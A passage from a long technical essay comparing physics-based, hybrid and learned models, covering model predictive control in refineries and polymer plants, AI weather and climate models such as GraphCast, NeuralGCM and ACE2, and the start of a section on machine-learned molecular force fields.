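| Industry | Linear models | Nonlinear models |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 13 |
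| Chemicals | 144 | 22 |
| Polymers | 17 | 21 |
| All, including other and unclassified | 4,542 | 93 |

The counts are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application, and the survey left out systems that operating companies built for themselves. Still, 98% of the reported controllers used linear models, and most of those models came from plant data. Only eight of the nonlinear applications came from Adersa and DOT Products, the two vendors whose nonlinear controllers used physical equations.

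### The cost of physical models

Qin and Badgwell's explanation is mainly economic. Process units differ so much that a company can seldom recover the cost of deriving a model from physics and chemistry. Qin and Badgwell contrast this with aerospace, where engineers could afford accurate physical models and were earlier to use control methods that depend on them.

Exxon Chemical did pay for a physics-based model. *Evolution of an Industrial Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller* (Young, Bartusiak and Fontaine) describes a polymer plant that started up in 1990 and that existing controllers could not handle. The company hired one university to model the reactor and another to design a controller, both on two-year contracts. The reactor model did not fit the plant data well, so Exxon's engineers changed its structure and re-estimated its constants. They finished testing the controller on the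 plant at the end of 1994. It at least halved the time needed to switch between products.

The physical models also extrapolated well to new operating conditions, and engineers could revise them more easily than fitted models when a plant's design changed. A change in the chemistry was harder to handle because engineers had to estimate the reaction constants again, and plants rarely supply enough data for all of them. But a physical model could also reduce maintenance, and Young and colleagues wanted a single one partly to avoid maintaining a collection of linear models for different products. Exxon later had DOT Products turn the controller into a commercial product, after considering what it would cost to maintain the software itself. DOT reported five applications in the 1999 survey.

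The ordinary controllers remained transparent even without the physics. *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, by Liu and Sharma, models a small reactor with five inputs and four outputs as a table of 20 gains, each with its step response. The engineer goes through the table cell by cell and removes four responses that are too weak to matter. In a second example, for a polypropylene plant, more hydrogen makes the molten plastic flow more easily, with a gain of 29.1, and more of a second ingredient lowers the plastic's density, with a gain of −23.7. Someone who knows the chemistry would notice at once if either sign were wrong.

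The largest controller in Qin and Badgwell's survey had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, so its table could have up to 170,649 cells. Nobody can take in a table that size, but an engineer can still check any one cell without understanding the rest.

The models were readable, but Qin and Badgwell found that the commercial controllers generally had no guarantee of stability, even with a perfect model. Engineers instead simulated each controller with altered gains and delays, which could not cover every combination of limits that the plant might reach. They did not consider stability a serious problem, and were more concerned with how to tell when a model was good enough to stop testing and how to find the cause when a controller performed badly.

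### A gain with the wrong sign

The sign of a gain matters much more than its exact size. Suppose an output is at 0 and its target is +2. Raising the input by one unit raises the output by 0.5, but the model has a gain of −0.5. A simple controller that tries to remove the whole error at each step will move the input by −4, because −0.5 × −4 = 2. The output instead falls to −2, so the error is now 4. The controller next moves the input by −8, the output falls to −6, and the error reaches 8 and keeps doubling with each step.

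If g is the true gain, m is the model's gain and the plant settles between moves, then

new error = (1 − g/m) × old error.

If the model gain has the wrong sign, g/m is negative and the error grows whatever the sizes of the two gains. The error shrinks when the sign is right and m is more than half of g. With a model gain ten times too high, the controller safely but slowly reduces the error, removing only a tenth of it at each step.

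More cautious moves slow the growth but don't stop it. Correcting the forecast against each new measurement doesn't help either, because this shifts the whole forecast up or down without changing the gain. In a real plant, the input would soon reach its limit, leaving a valve fully open when it should be closing, or fully closed when it should be opening.

### Neural networks in polymer plants

A refinery unit may run near the same conditions for months, but a polymer plant switches between grades of plastic every few days, and its gains change with each switch. If the gains vary by a factor of ten, no single linear model works well. A controller using a model fitted to the most sensitive grade removes only a tenth of the error per step at the least sensitive grade. If the model is instead fitted to the least sensitive grade, each step multiplies the error at the most sensitive grade by 1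 − 10 = −9, so the output swings ever more widely. Plastic made during a slow or unsteady switch often has to be sold as second-rate.

The Texas company Pavilion Technologies used neural networks for this problem. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (1999), Piche, Keeler and colleagues rejected physical models as expensive and specific to one process. They also wanted to avoid testing a plant at every grade. In their design, a neural network trained on the plant's records predicts the value at which each output will settle for given inputs, and a simple linear model describes how quickly it gets there. When the operator asks for a new grade, the controller calculates the network's gain at the current and final settings, then gradually changes the linear model's gain from the first value to the second.

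Piche and colleagues applied the design to a Chevron reactor that made 230,000 tons of polyethylene a year. They trained the network on two years of records and ran no step tests. The average time for a grade change fell by half, and so did the variance of the melt index, which measures how easily the molten plastic flows. Unplanned shutdowns stopped. All the paper's authors worked for Pavilion. They compared the plant with its own earlier performance, so the result doesn't show that a neural network was better than a physical model. Exxon's physical controller had achieved a similar improvement in grade changes. Pavilion's advantage was that it could reuse most of the method at the next plant, and it reported more than 50 applications.

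### Ten objections to neural networks

In 2003 Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, gave ten reasons why nobody should use ordinary neural networks to control a manufacturing plant. Several of the reasons overlap, and the last simply asks why anyone would choose an unsuitable technology. The technical case rests mostly on gains:

- A network's gain can have the wrong sign, so that valves close when they should open.
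- Its gain can fall to zero, especially outside the training data. The controller then calculates enormous moves, because it divides the error by the gain.
- A network that predicts outputs accurately can still have badly wrong slopes, as happened in the vinyl acetate benchmark.

Turner and Guiver also point out that companies had to add safeguards to their neural networks, such as fixed limits on the gains or a simpler model that took over when the network was unreliable. They ask why engineers should accept faults in software that they would not accept in a valve.

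Turner and Guiver worked for Aspen Technology, Pavilion's competitor, and their paper promotes a new Aspen controller. Aspen's earlier product had used a neural network with this kind of protection, gradually switching from the network to a linear model when a confidence index was low. The paper reports no trial in which the two companies' controllers ran the same plant. But the argument about gains does not depend on who made it, and Pavilion had already begun to let its customers limit the gains.

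An ordinary network can have a gain of the wrong sign even when each of its units has a curve that always rises. A common unit uses tanh(x), which rises everywhere, from −1 to 1. A network adds and subtracts many such curves. The combination 3 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(2x) also rises from −1 to 1 overall, but its slope at x = 0 is −1. If the data have a gap there, they can't rule out this dip.

### Limits built into the network

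Aspen's alternative was the bounded derivative network, which keeps every gain between limits set by the engineer. The patent, by Turner, Guiver and colleagues (2008), in *Computer Method and Apparatus for Constraining a Non-Linear Approximator*, replaces tanh(x) with the curve

f(x) = αx + β ln(cosh x).

The slope of this curve is α + β tanh(x). Since tanh(x) lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between α − β and α + β when β is positive. With α = 1.1 and β = 1, it stays between 0.1 and 2.1. Far from the data, the curve approaches a straight line with a nonzero slope, whereas tanh(x) goes flat.

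Each unit in the network multiplies its input by one weight, v, and its output by another, c, so it contributes cv times the slope of its curve to the gain. If c and v have the same sign, the contribution is positive. The slope here lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so a unit with v = 0.5 and c = 2 contributes between 0.1 and 2.1, and a unit with v = −0.3 and c = −1 contributes between 0.03 and 0.63. A network of these two units has a gain between 0.13 and 2.73, whatever the values of this input and all the others. The training software may only make weight changes that keep the calculated range inside the engineer's limits.

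This is a hard constraint that covers every possible input. According to Turner and Guiver, Pavilion's training method checked the gains only at a small sample of points, much as the penalty in the tank example applied only at listed water levels. Pavilion's controller could also cap the two gains used for a grade change. This keeps their sign right during the change, but the network still determines the final settings, so a wrong slope can affect them.

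The built-in limits only partly resolve one of Turner and Guiver's own objections. Suppose two inputs affect one output with gains of 1 and 1, and another with gains of 1 and 1.01. All four gains have the right sign and a reasonable size. To raise the second output by one unit without changing the first, the controller must move one input by +100 and the other by −100. Limits on individual gains prevent this only if they are tight enough to keep the two outputs' responses clearly different. Qin and Badgwell describe the usual remedies of penalising large moves or giving up separate control of the outputs.

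As with the tank, the guarantee covers only the model. Liu and Sharma cite a 2020 article by Bindlish about a Dow process in which a real gain changes sign. If an engineer forced that gain to be positive everywhere in the model, the controller would push the process the wrong way whenever the true gain was negative. The patent allows engineers to constrain some relationships and not others, so they can leave this gain unconstrained, but they then lose the guarantee for it.

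A network with fixed signs cannot represent a curve that rises and then falls. Turner and colleagues therefore state in the patent that their model is "not a universal approximator", although the 2003 paper describes it as one. This limitation matters little when the true relationship only rises or only falls.

Tighter limits can even improve the fit. In Liu and Sharma's polypropylene example, the model's typical error for the melt index is 0.022 when the engineer allows gains up to 10,000, and it falls to 0.010 when the engineer lowers the maximum to 100. Every model that satisfies the tighter limit also satisfies the looser one, so the better model was allowed under both. The training software found it only after the tighter limit made the search easier. The same change did not improve the fit for density.

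### A network trained on a physical model

Aspen's network also let companies use physical knowledge without running physical equations in the controller. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes how Dow did this at a plant with seven reactors in a row. Changes in reactor temperature took two to seven days to affect polymer quality, and the gains varied by a factor of up to 20. The laboratory measured quality only once or twice a day.

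Dow already had a validated physical model of the reactions, which it used offline to choose temperatures. The commercial controller accepted only a bounded derivative network, so Dow's engineers ran the physical model about 50,000 times under different conditions, trained the network on the results and adjusted it with plant data. They checked that its gains kept the same sign over the whole operating range and that these signs matched those in the physical model.

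The controller had been in continuous use since October 2012 and kept quality steadier than the offline method had. Some of that improvement must have come from feedback, because the new controller used laboratory results to correct itself. Dow didn't test the physical model in the same role, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, was lost by replacing it with a network. The simulations made up for the shortage of data but carried over any errors in the physical model, which only the adjustment to plant data could reduce. Dow also still had to pay for building a physical model, the expense that had led most of the industry to use fitted models.

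### Independent shutdown systems

Plants can accept a less transparent model in the optimising controller because they rely on a separate shutdown system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, to prevent accidents. If a reactor becomes too hot, the shutdown system cuts off the feed whatever the controller is doing. Relief valves and other equipment provide further protection.

The international standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for these shutdown systems in the process industries. It grades each protective function by how often it may fail when needed: less than once in 10 times at level 1, less than once in 100 at level 2 and less than once in 1,000 at level 3. A function's specification can be short, such as "close the feed valve within five seconds if the temperature exceeds 250°C". Engineers can test the function by sending the system a false high reading, without knowing anything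 about the controller's model.

The protection a shutdown system gives has limits. Suppose a controller lets the temperature reach the shutdown limit once in ten years, and the shutdown fails once in 100 times. The reactor will then overheat dangerously about once in 1,000 years. If a worse controller reaches the limit every year, the reactor will overheat about once in 100 years with the same shutdown system. The calculation assumes that whatever misleads the controller leaves the shutdown system unaffected, which is why the two should not share a sensor. The shutdown system also acts only on dangers that engineers have foreseen and can measure. Aircraft designers similarly pair a complex controller with a simple guard, but the guard cannot make an aircraft safe by stopping it in flight.

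The controller also has simpler safeguards. Qin and Badgwell report that the leading products switched themselves off if they lost a critical measurement. The plant then returns to its basic control loops, which hold individual flows, temperatures and pressures at fixed values.

### Learned controllers

Standard practice has changed slowly. Liu and Sharma's 2023 book chapter still teaches engineers to build a table of gains and to set a minimum and maximum for each one in a nonlinear model. Newer Aspen software automates much of the earlier work, such as choosing usable stretches of data and fitting the response curves. This further reduces the work needed to fit a model, and the engineer still has the same kind of table to inspect.

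A few plants have installed controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that such a controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the controller permanently in 2023. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand, so the trial did not compare the learned controller with a working predictive one. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several controllers of the same type were working together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

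These controllers have no table where engineers can look up the sign of a gain. Engineers can change one reading at a time on a simulator and see which way the valve moves, but this covers only the cases they try. Without a built-in limit like the bounded derivative network's, the plant relies more on its shutdown system to contain a wrong move.

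## Weather forecasting and climate simulation

Weather forecasting tests the value of physical structure more directly than process control does, because since about 2022 researchers have been able to run forecasts with and without physical equations for the same days and check both against what happened. Training data are plentiful, with global records going back decades, so the crossover formula would favour learned models on ordinary days, and the comparisons show that they do perform better. The dispute is about weather hotter, colder or windier than anything in the record, and about climates that nobody has observed.

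### Three designs

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical simulation called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The IFS divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one time step after another. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than the cells, so the IFS represents their effects with simplified formulas. Scientists adjust the constants in these formulas to fit observations, so the IFS is not a pure white-box model, though it is close to one. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, so the relevant benefit is robustness rather than transparency.

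In the years covered by the studies below, ECMWF ran the IFS both as a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and as an ensemble of 50 runs from slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 runs predict a temperature above 35°C, the forecast probability is 20%.

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google Research, keeps the equations for large-scale air movement (the dynamical core) and replaces the simplified formulas for small-scale processes with a neural network. *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the core is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how changing any of the network's weights would alter a forecast many steps later. The developers began training with six-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to five days. Bioreactor modellers use much the same design when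 they put a network inside the mass balances and solve the equations forward.

Google's GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 contain no physical equations. In models of this kind, a network takes the current state of the atmosphere and usually an earlier one, and predicts the change over the next several hours:

next state = current state + f(current state, previous state).

The model then uses its own prediction as the current state and repeats the step. GraphCast produces one forecast and learns by minimising squared error. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce many possible futures. GenCast starts each one from random noise and refines it in stages, while WeatherNext 2 feeds random numbers into the network, which produces a complete future state in one pass.

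GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Learned models like these can also make a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the IFS needs a supercomputer.

### Training data from physical models

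Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by running a version of its physical model, the IFS, over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The physical model filled in the places and heights where no instrument took a reading. Forecasting centres use a similar procedure to estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each new forecast, and learned models generally start from that estimate.

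In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has changed where physical modelling is needed but has not removed the need for it. Worse physical models would mean worse training data, starting states and benchmarks. A few newer systems forecast directly from observations, but Beucler and colleagues note that even these use observational products that incorporate physical modelling.

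Physical equations helped produce GraphCast's training data, as they did for the network that Dow's engineers trained on 50,000 runs of a physical reactor model. GraphCast itself contains no physical equations, but its success doesn't show that a forecasting centre could have done without the physics.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models could forecast values beyond their training range. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond these limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record, using only land outside Antarctica. Because the limits were monthly, an unusually mild January day could count as a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751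 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

The 249,087 records include repeats of the same event, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days. The team got the same result when it repeated the test with only the largest record in each cell and month, which removes some of the repetition in time.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all of 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, except that Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models also forecast too few records, and the further a value went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it.

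The error grew almost linearly with the size of the excess. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the learned models have a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Physical equations have no such cap, so the IFS simulates a record-breaking heatwave by solving the same equations it uses for any other weather.

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell can be misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES and GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

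### Averages and single simulations

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES and GraphCast forecast different things. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which has the lowest expected squared error. HRES simulates one possible outcome, and nothing pulls it towards the mean.

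A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that temperatures at some place vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, and that a simulation predicts each day's departure from normal with a random error of 2°C. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 times the simulated departure, because

4² / (4² + 2²) = 0.8.

Over all days, the shrunken forecast has a typical error of 1.8°C and the simulation has one of 2°C. But on days that turn out 12°C above normal, the simulation is right on average and its typical error is still 2°C, while the shrunken forecast averages 9.6°C above normal and has a typical error of 2.9°C. The ranking reverses on these days even though the two forecasts contain the same information, since multiplying or dividing by 0.8 converts one into the other.

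The shortfall in this example is always a fifth of the true departure, so it also grows in a straight line, reaching 3.2°C on a day 16°C above normal, even though the calculation has no cap. The straight line that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence for a cap.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar reversal among purely physical forecasts. For record heat, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, and its error was much smaller. Neither forecast used machine learning, although HRES's finer grid may explain part of the difference.

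Averaging does not easily explain all of Zhang and colleagues' findings. They also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts, and counted how many records it caught and how many of its warnings were correct. A model would do almost the same on this test if all its forecasts were multiplied by 0.8, because raising them again would recover the missed records. HRES still did better than GraphCast. However, they scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, so the two models had to catch somewhat different records.

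### Probability forecasts for 2022

Comparing full probability forecasts avoids the problem, because every model then gives the whole range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared such forecasts of 2022 land temperatures, up to five days ahead, from the IFS ensemble, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). They again used 1979–2017 to define records.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the record heat values were higher than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its heat record, the temperature was higher than in all 50 IFS runs started only 12 hours earlier. The learned models had assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

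The raw IFS ensemble is a weak opponent in one respect. Its runs are too similar to one another near the ground, especially on the warm side, and meteorologists know this. Many weather services correct the forecasts statistically before they publish them. Wessel and colleagues tried a standard correction, which replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term

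variance = γ + δ·s²

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the ensemble. They fitted the constants separately for each grid cell and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

The corrected IFS missed only 9–16% of the records, about the same as WeatherNext 2. So most of the raw ensemble's excess misses came from a fault that a few fitted constants could repair. The corrected IFS is a simple grey-box model. It adds a learned correction to a physical default, as Thompson and Kramer's model of penicillin fermentation does.

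Wider forecasts miss fewer records partly because they predict more of them, so the miss rate alone can make a forecast look better than it is. The table adds two measures for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Records above every member, all lead times | Records observed per 100 forecast | Improvement in Brier score over raw IFS |
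|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS ensemble | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| Corrected IFS | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 94–96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The correction went too far and produced too many forecasts of records, but it still closed more than half the gap to WeatherNext 2 in the Brier score. The remaining gap is a real advantage for the learned model, at least over this form of correction. Weather services use more elaborate corrections, and forecasters add their own judgement.

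The choice of reference data also affected the result. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimate contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The main comparison used the operational estimate. Against ERA5, the two learned models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. In that test, 62–63% of records exceeded every IFS ensemble member's forecast, compared with 50–52% for the learned models. The learned models still did better, but by much less than in the main comparison.

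This answers Zhang and colleagues only for heat. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, in a single year, and temperature is a relatively smooth quantity that gives large samples. Nobody has made a comparable test of record cold or wind. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same history, but for heat these models have not done worse than the physical ensemble.

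### Local records and new kinds of weather

A learned model may forecast record-breaking weather in one region because its training data includes similar weather from other regions. Messori and colleagues describe the 2024 rainstorm in Dubai, which brought about twice as much rain as any storm in the training data for that region. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar storms in other regions. But another model, FourCastNet, could not properly predict the most powerful tropical cyclones when researchers removed strong cyclones in all regions from its training data.

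The records in both studies are therefore an easier test than they seem. A temperature that is new for London in July may be ordinary in Madrid, so the network may have learned from similar temperatures elsewhere.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of learned and physical models and found only a handful that dealt explicitly with record-breaking events. Most of those favoured physical models. For extremes within the range of the training data, learned models were generally competitive and often better on temperature, while physical models were more often better at predicting the peak strength of storms. The review covered only journal articles, so it did not include Wessel and colleagues' preprint.

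There is little evidence that a physical core helps a model forecast record-breaking weather. In an appendix, Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 2020 temperatures at an altitude of about 1.5 km. It beat the IFS at most thresholds, but the difference was not statistically significant for record temperatures.

Other ways of combining physics with learning have a better record on extremes. Most of the hybrids that Messori and colleagues reviewed add a learned correction to a physical forecast, and these consistently improved on the physical forecast alone. Some researchers have also fed a learned model's forecast into a physical model. In one study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, a detailed regional model took the weather at its borders from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, instead of from an American physical model. This extended the lead time of useful forecasts of 400 mm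 of rain from 3 days to 8.5. Learned models forecast large-scale patterns well but often underestimate local intensity, which in this study came from the physical model.

### NeuralGCM over a warmer ocean

Climate simulation involves a much larger shift, because modellers want to know how typical weather and its extremes would change under conditions that no instrument has recorded. Beucler and colleagues point out that history contains only one slow warming, in which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together. A model cannot easily learn the separate effect of each influence from that one example.

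In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) warmed the entire sea surface in NeuralGCM by up to 4°C. The model was trained only on weather from 2001 to 2018, and sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2°C from year to year. The team ran three 36-year simulations at 2°C of warming and three at 4°C, and compared them with seven physical climate models at 4°C. They also ran 20 one-year simulations at each of 1, 2, 3 and 4°C.

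In NeuralGCM, rainfall rose by about 4.1% for each degree of sea warming, close to the 3.4% in the physical models. NeuralGCM also reproduced the extra warming high above the tropics, which physical models predict because rising moist air releases more heat as its water condenses.

In the 2°C simulations, the air near the surface warmed by 0.97°C per degree of sea warming, close to the physical models' 1.05°C. In the 4°C simulations, it warmed by only 0.75°C per degree. The air therefore warmed by 1.9°C over the first two degrees of sea warming, but by only another 1.1°C over the next two. Chen and colleagues say that some underestimate is to be expected because NeuralGCM has no land feedbacks. But it had none at 2°C either, so this alone does not explain why the response weakened. The drop was smaller in the one-year runs, which gave 0.89°C per degree at 4°C.

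NeuralGCM simulated wind patterns less reliably. In the physical models, the belts of strong westerly wind in both hemispheres moved towards the poles by 0.38° of latitude per degree of warming. In NeuralGCM, the northern belt showed no statistically significant shift, and the southern one moved 0.64° towards the equator. NeuralGCM also failed to reproduce a weakening of the tropical circulation.

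The largest errors were in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which NeuralGCM cooled far too much over the tropics. In recent decades the sea has warmed and the lower stratosphere has cooled, but the cooling came mainly from rising carbon dioxide and falling ozone, neither of which NeuralGCM receives as an input. Chen and colleagues think the model probably learned to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere, then applied that association in an experiment where only the sea had changed.

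For numerical stability, the team also had to hold the global average surface pressure fixed. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so this fixes the total mass of the atmosphere. This hard constraint is sound because the real total hardly changes, but the need for it shows that the physical core alone could not guarantee stability. Baxter and colleagues used the same setting, and all 37 of their NeuralGCM runs stayed stable for more than 40 years.

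The physical models are used here as a reference, but they may be wrong. Nobody has observed an ocean 4°C warmer, and physical models give different estimates of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide rises. A hybrid that matches them generalises as they do and reproduces their errors.

### A learned climate emulator

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, simulates the climate without a physical core. A neural network advances the state of the atmosphere six hours at a time, under two hard constraints that keep the total mass of dry air fixed and the global moisture budget balanced. Beucler and colleagues, who include developers of ACE2, say that century-long simulations made these constraints necessary. The hybrid model also ended up with a fixed mass of air. At a similar resolution, ACE2 runs about 130 times faster than the physical model it imitates.

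*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) found that ACE2 matched or beat NeuralGCM on most of the regional temperature trends it examined for 1981–2014. For example, ACE2 better reproduced how warming varied with height outside the tropics. The paper calls this surprising because NeuralGCM has a dynamical core. However, ACE2 had the advantage of receiving the carbon dioxide level as an input, and most of the period was in both models' training data. Both models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the American Southwest.

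*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models more fairly. All were supposed to train on ERA5 up to 2014 and then simulate the years to 2024 from sea temperatures and sea ice. The organisers withheld the carbon dioxide level because it has risen so steadily that a network could learn to identify the year from it and then reproduce that year's El Niño from the training data.

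A version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide as an input underestimated the warming of the last decade. NeuralGCM, which has a physical core, came closer to the observed warming. Two versions of ArchesWeather also came closer, but they have no physical core, like ACE2, so the core cannot fully explain the difference. The models' predictions diverged from one another when the organisers raised sea temperatures by 2°C and 4°C.

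Withholding an input has a drawback, as it did in the vinyl acetate hybrids. A model without carbon dioxide as an input cannot be used to predict the effect of changing carbon dioxide while sea temperature stays the same. Models with that input can still fail to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, as Beucler and colleagues report from two experiments. One version of ACE2 was trained on a physical model's simulation of recent history. When its developers let the sea warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the simulated air warmed far less than in the physical model.

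Developers trained another version on simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It correctly predicted the climate at three times today's level, which was not in its training data. But when the developers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere settled into the new climate within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed. This violated conservation of energy, which they had not built into the model.

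The developers fixed both problems by adding training data from runs of the physical model in which sea temperatures rose while carbon dioxide varied randomly, so that the two no longer moved together. The new version separated the two effects much better and needed about 25% fewer samples than either of its predecessors. A physical model separates them through its equations for radiation, but ACE2 had to learn the separation from examples that only a physical model could supply, and it needs new examples for every further influence, such as aerosols.

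The Climate Modeling Alliance decides which parts of its climate model to learn from data based on whether today's observations cover future conditions. The model keeps physical equations for radiation and for the conservation of mass and energy. It learns how snow behaves from observations because the conditions that will affect snow in a warmer world probably already exist at another latitude or altitude. The learned part operates within equations that conserve water and energy. The approach depends on judging correctly which conditions are already in the data. Beucler and colleagues, who include members of the Alliance, call the assumption about snow plausible, not proven.

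### What forecasting centres do now

Some major forecasting centres run learned models beside physical ones, the researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. ECMWF has developed a learned model, AIFS, and still runs its physical model, the IFS. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping both kinds, and co-author Erich Fischer called their findings a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly. Even a centre convinced by Wessel and colleagues would need a physical model to supply starting states and new training data.

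In 2025 ECMWF ran a real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. Messori and colleagues report that the best entry combined a physical model with AIFS, applying a learned correction to both. It finished ahead of six operational centres and of AIFS alone.

Learned models have advanced furthest in forecasting hurricane tracks. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes the 2025 season as their coming of age. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model led again in 2026. By early September, the model had predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than any other publicly available model. It had also beaten the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters can consult all the models.

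The Atlantic part of that sample is small. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports a quiet year there and a record number of storms in the Pacific. The result also does not extend to every learned model. After Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf coast in October, Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) called DeepMind's forecast a great success but stressed how much AI models differ.

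Learned models have had more trouble forecasting a storm's strength than its path. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, the models often forecast storms that were too weak. Beucler and colleagues link this to the ERA5 reanalysis, which has its own errors in tropical cyclone strength. A small learned correction recovered much of the missing skill in forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023.

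## Molecular force fields and protein structure prediction

Researchers who model molecules have removed physical constraints one at a time, so the value of each is easier to see than in weather forecasting, where researchers mostly compared complete physical models with complete learned ones. Energy conservation requires the forces in a simulation to come from a single energy function, so that they cannot create energy. Rotational symmetry requires predictions to rotate with the molecule. Developers who dropped energy conservation had serious problems, and the leading force fields now conserve energy. AlphaFold 3 and some of the best force fields work without built-in rotational symmetry.

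A force field predicts the force on every atom from the positions of all the atoms. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), then recalculates the forces and repeats, often a million times or more. The forces follow from quantum mechanics, whose equations physicists know but can solve only slowly. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, note that the computation required by the usual quantum method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that required by a learned force field grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Developers therefore train networks to imitate quantum calculations.

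Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, point out that force fields imitate a law that is fully known, whereas most machine learning deals with data whose laws are unknown or don't exist. Energy conservation and rotational symmetry follow exactly from that law, so building them into a model carries little risk of misspecification. The main drawback is the extra computing and engineering.

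### Forces as the slope of an energy

In a conservative force field, the network produces one number, the total energy V, and the software calculates the force on atom j as the downhill slope of V with respect to that atom's position:

force on atom j = −∂V/∂rⱼ.

Atoms that move and return to their starting positions have the same potential energy V as before, whatever route they took, just as a hiker who walks a loop ends at the starting height. It is therefore a hard constraint that the forces do no net work over any such loop.

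A direct force field has the network output the forces instead of deriving them from the energy V. This is faster because finding the slopes of V requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about one to two times as much computation as the forward pass. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) estimate that a conservative model typically needs two to three times as much computation as a direct one in use, and about three times as much in training.

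A single particle on a flat surface shows what can go wrong. Suppose a spring pulls it towards the centre with the force (−x, −y), and a direct model learns

(−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x).

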